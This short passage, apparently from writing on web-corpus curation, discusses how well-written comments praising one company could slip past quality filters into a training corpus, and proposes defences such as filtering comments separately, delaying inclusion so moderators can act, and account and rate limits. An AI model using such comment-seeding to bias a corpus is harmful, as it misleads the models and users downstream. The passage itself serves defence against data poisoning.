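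Filtering comments separately would lose less useful discussion than removing them all, but a well-written comment that praises one company over another could still pass a quality filter. Excluding recent comments would give moderators, if the site has any, time to delete such a comment before it enters a corpus. Site owners can also reduce the number of these comments by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post.
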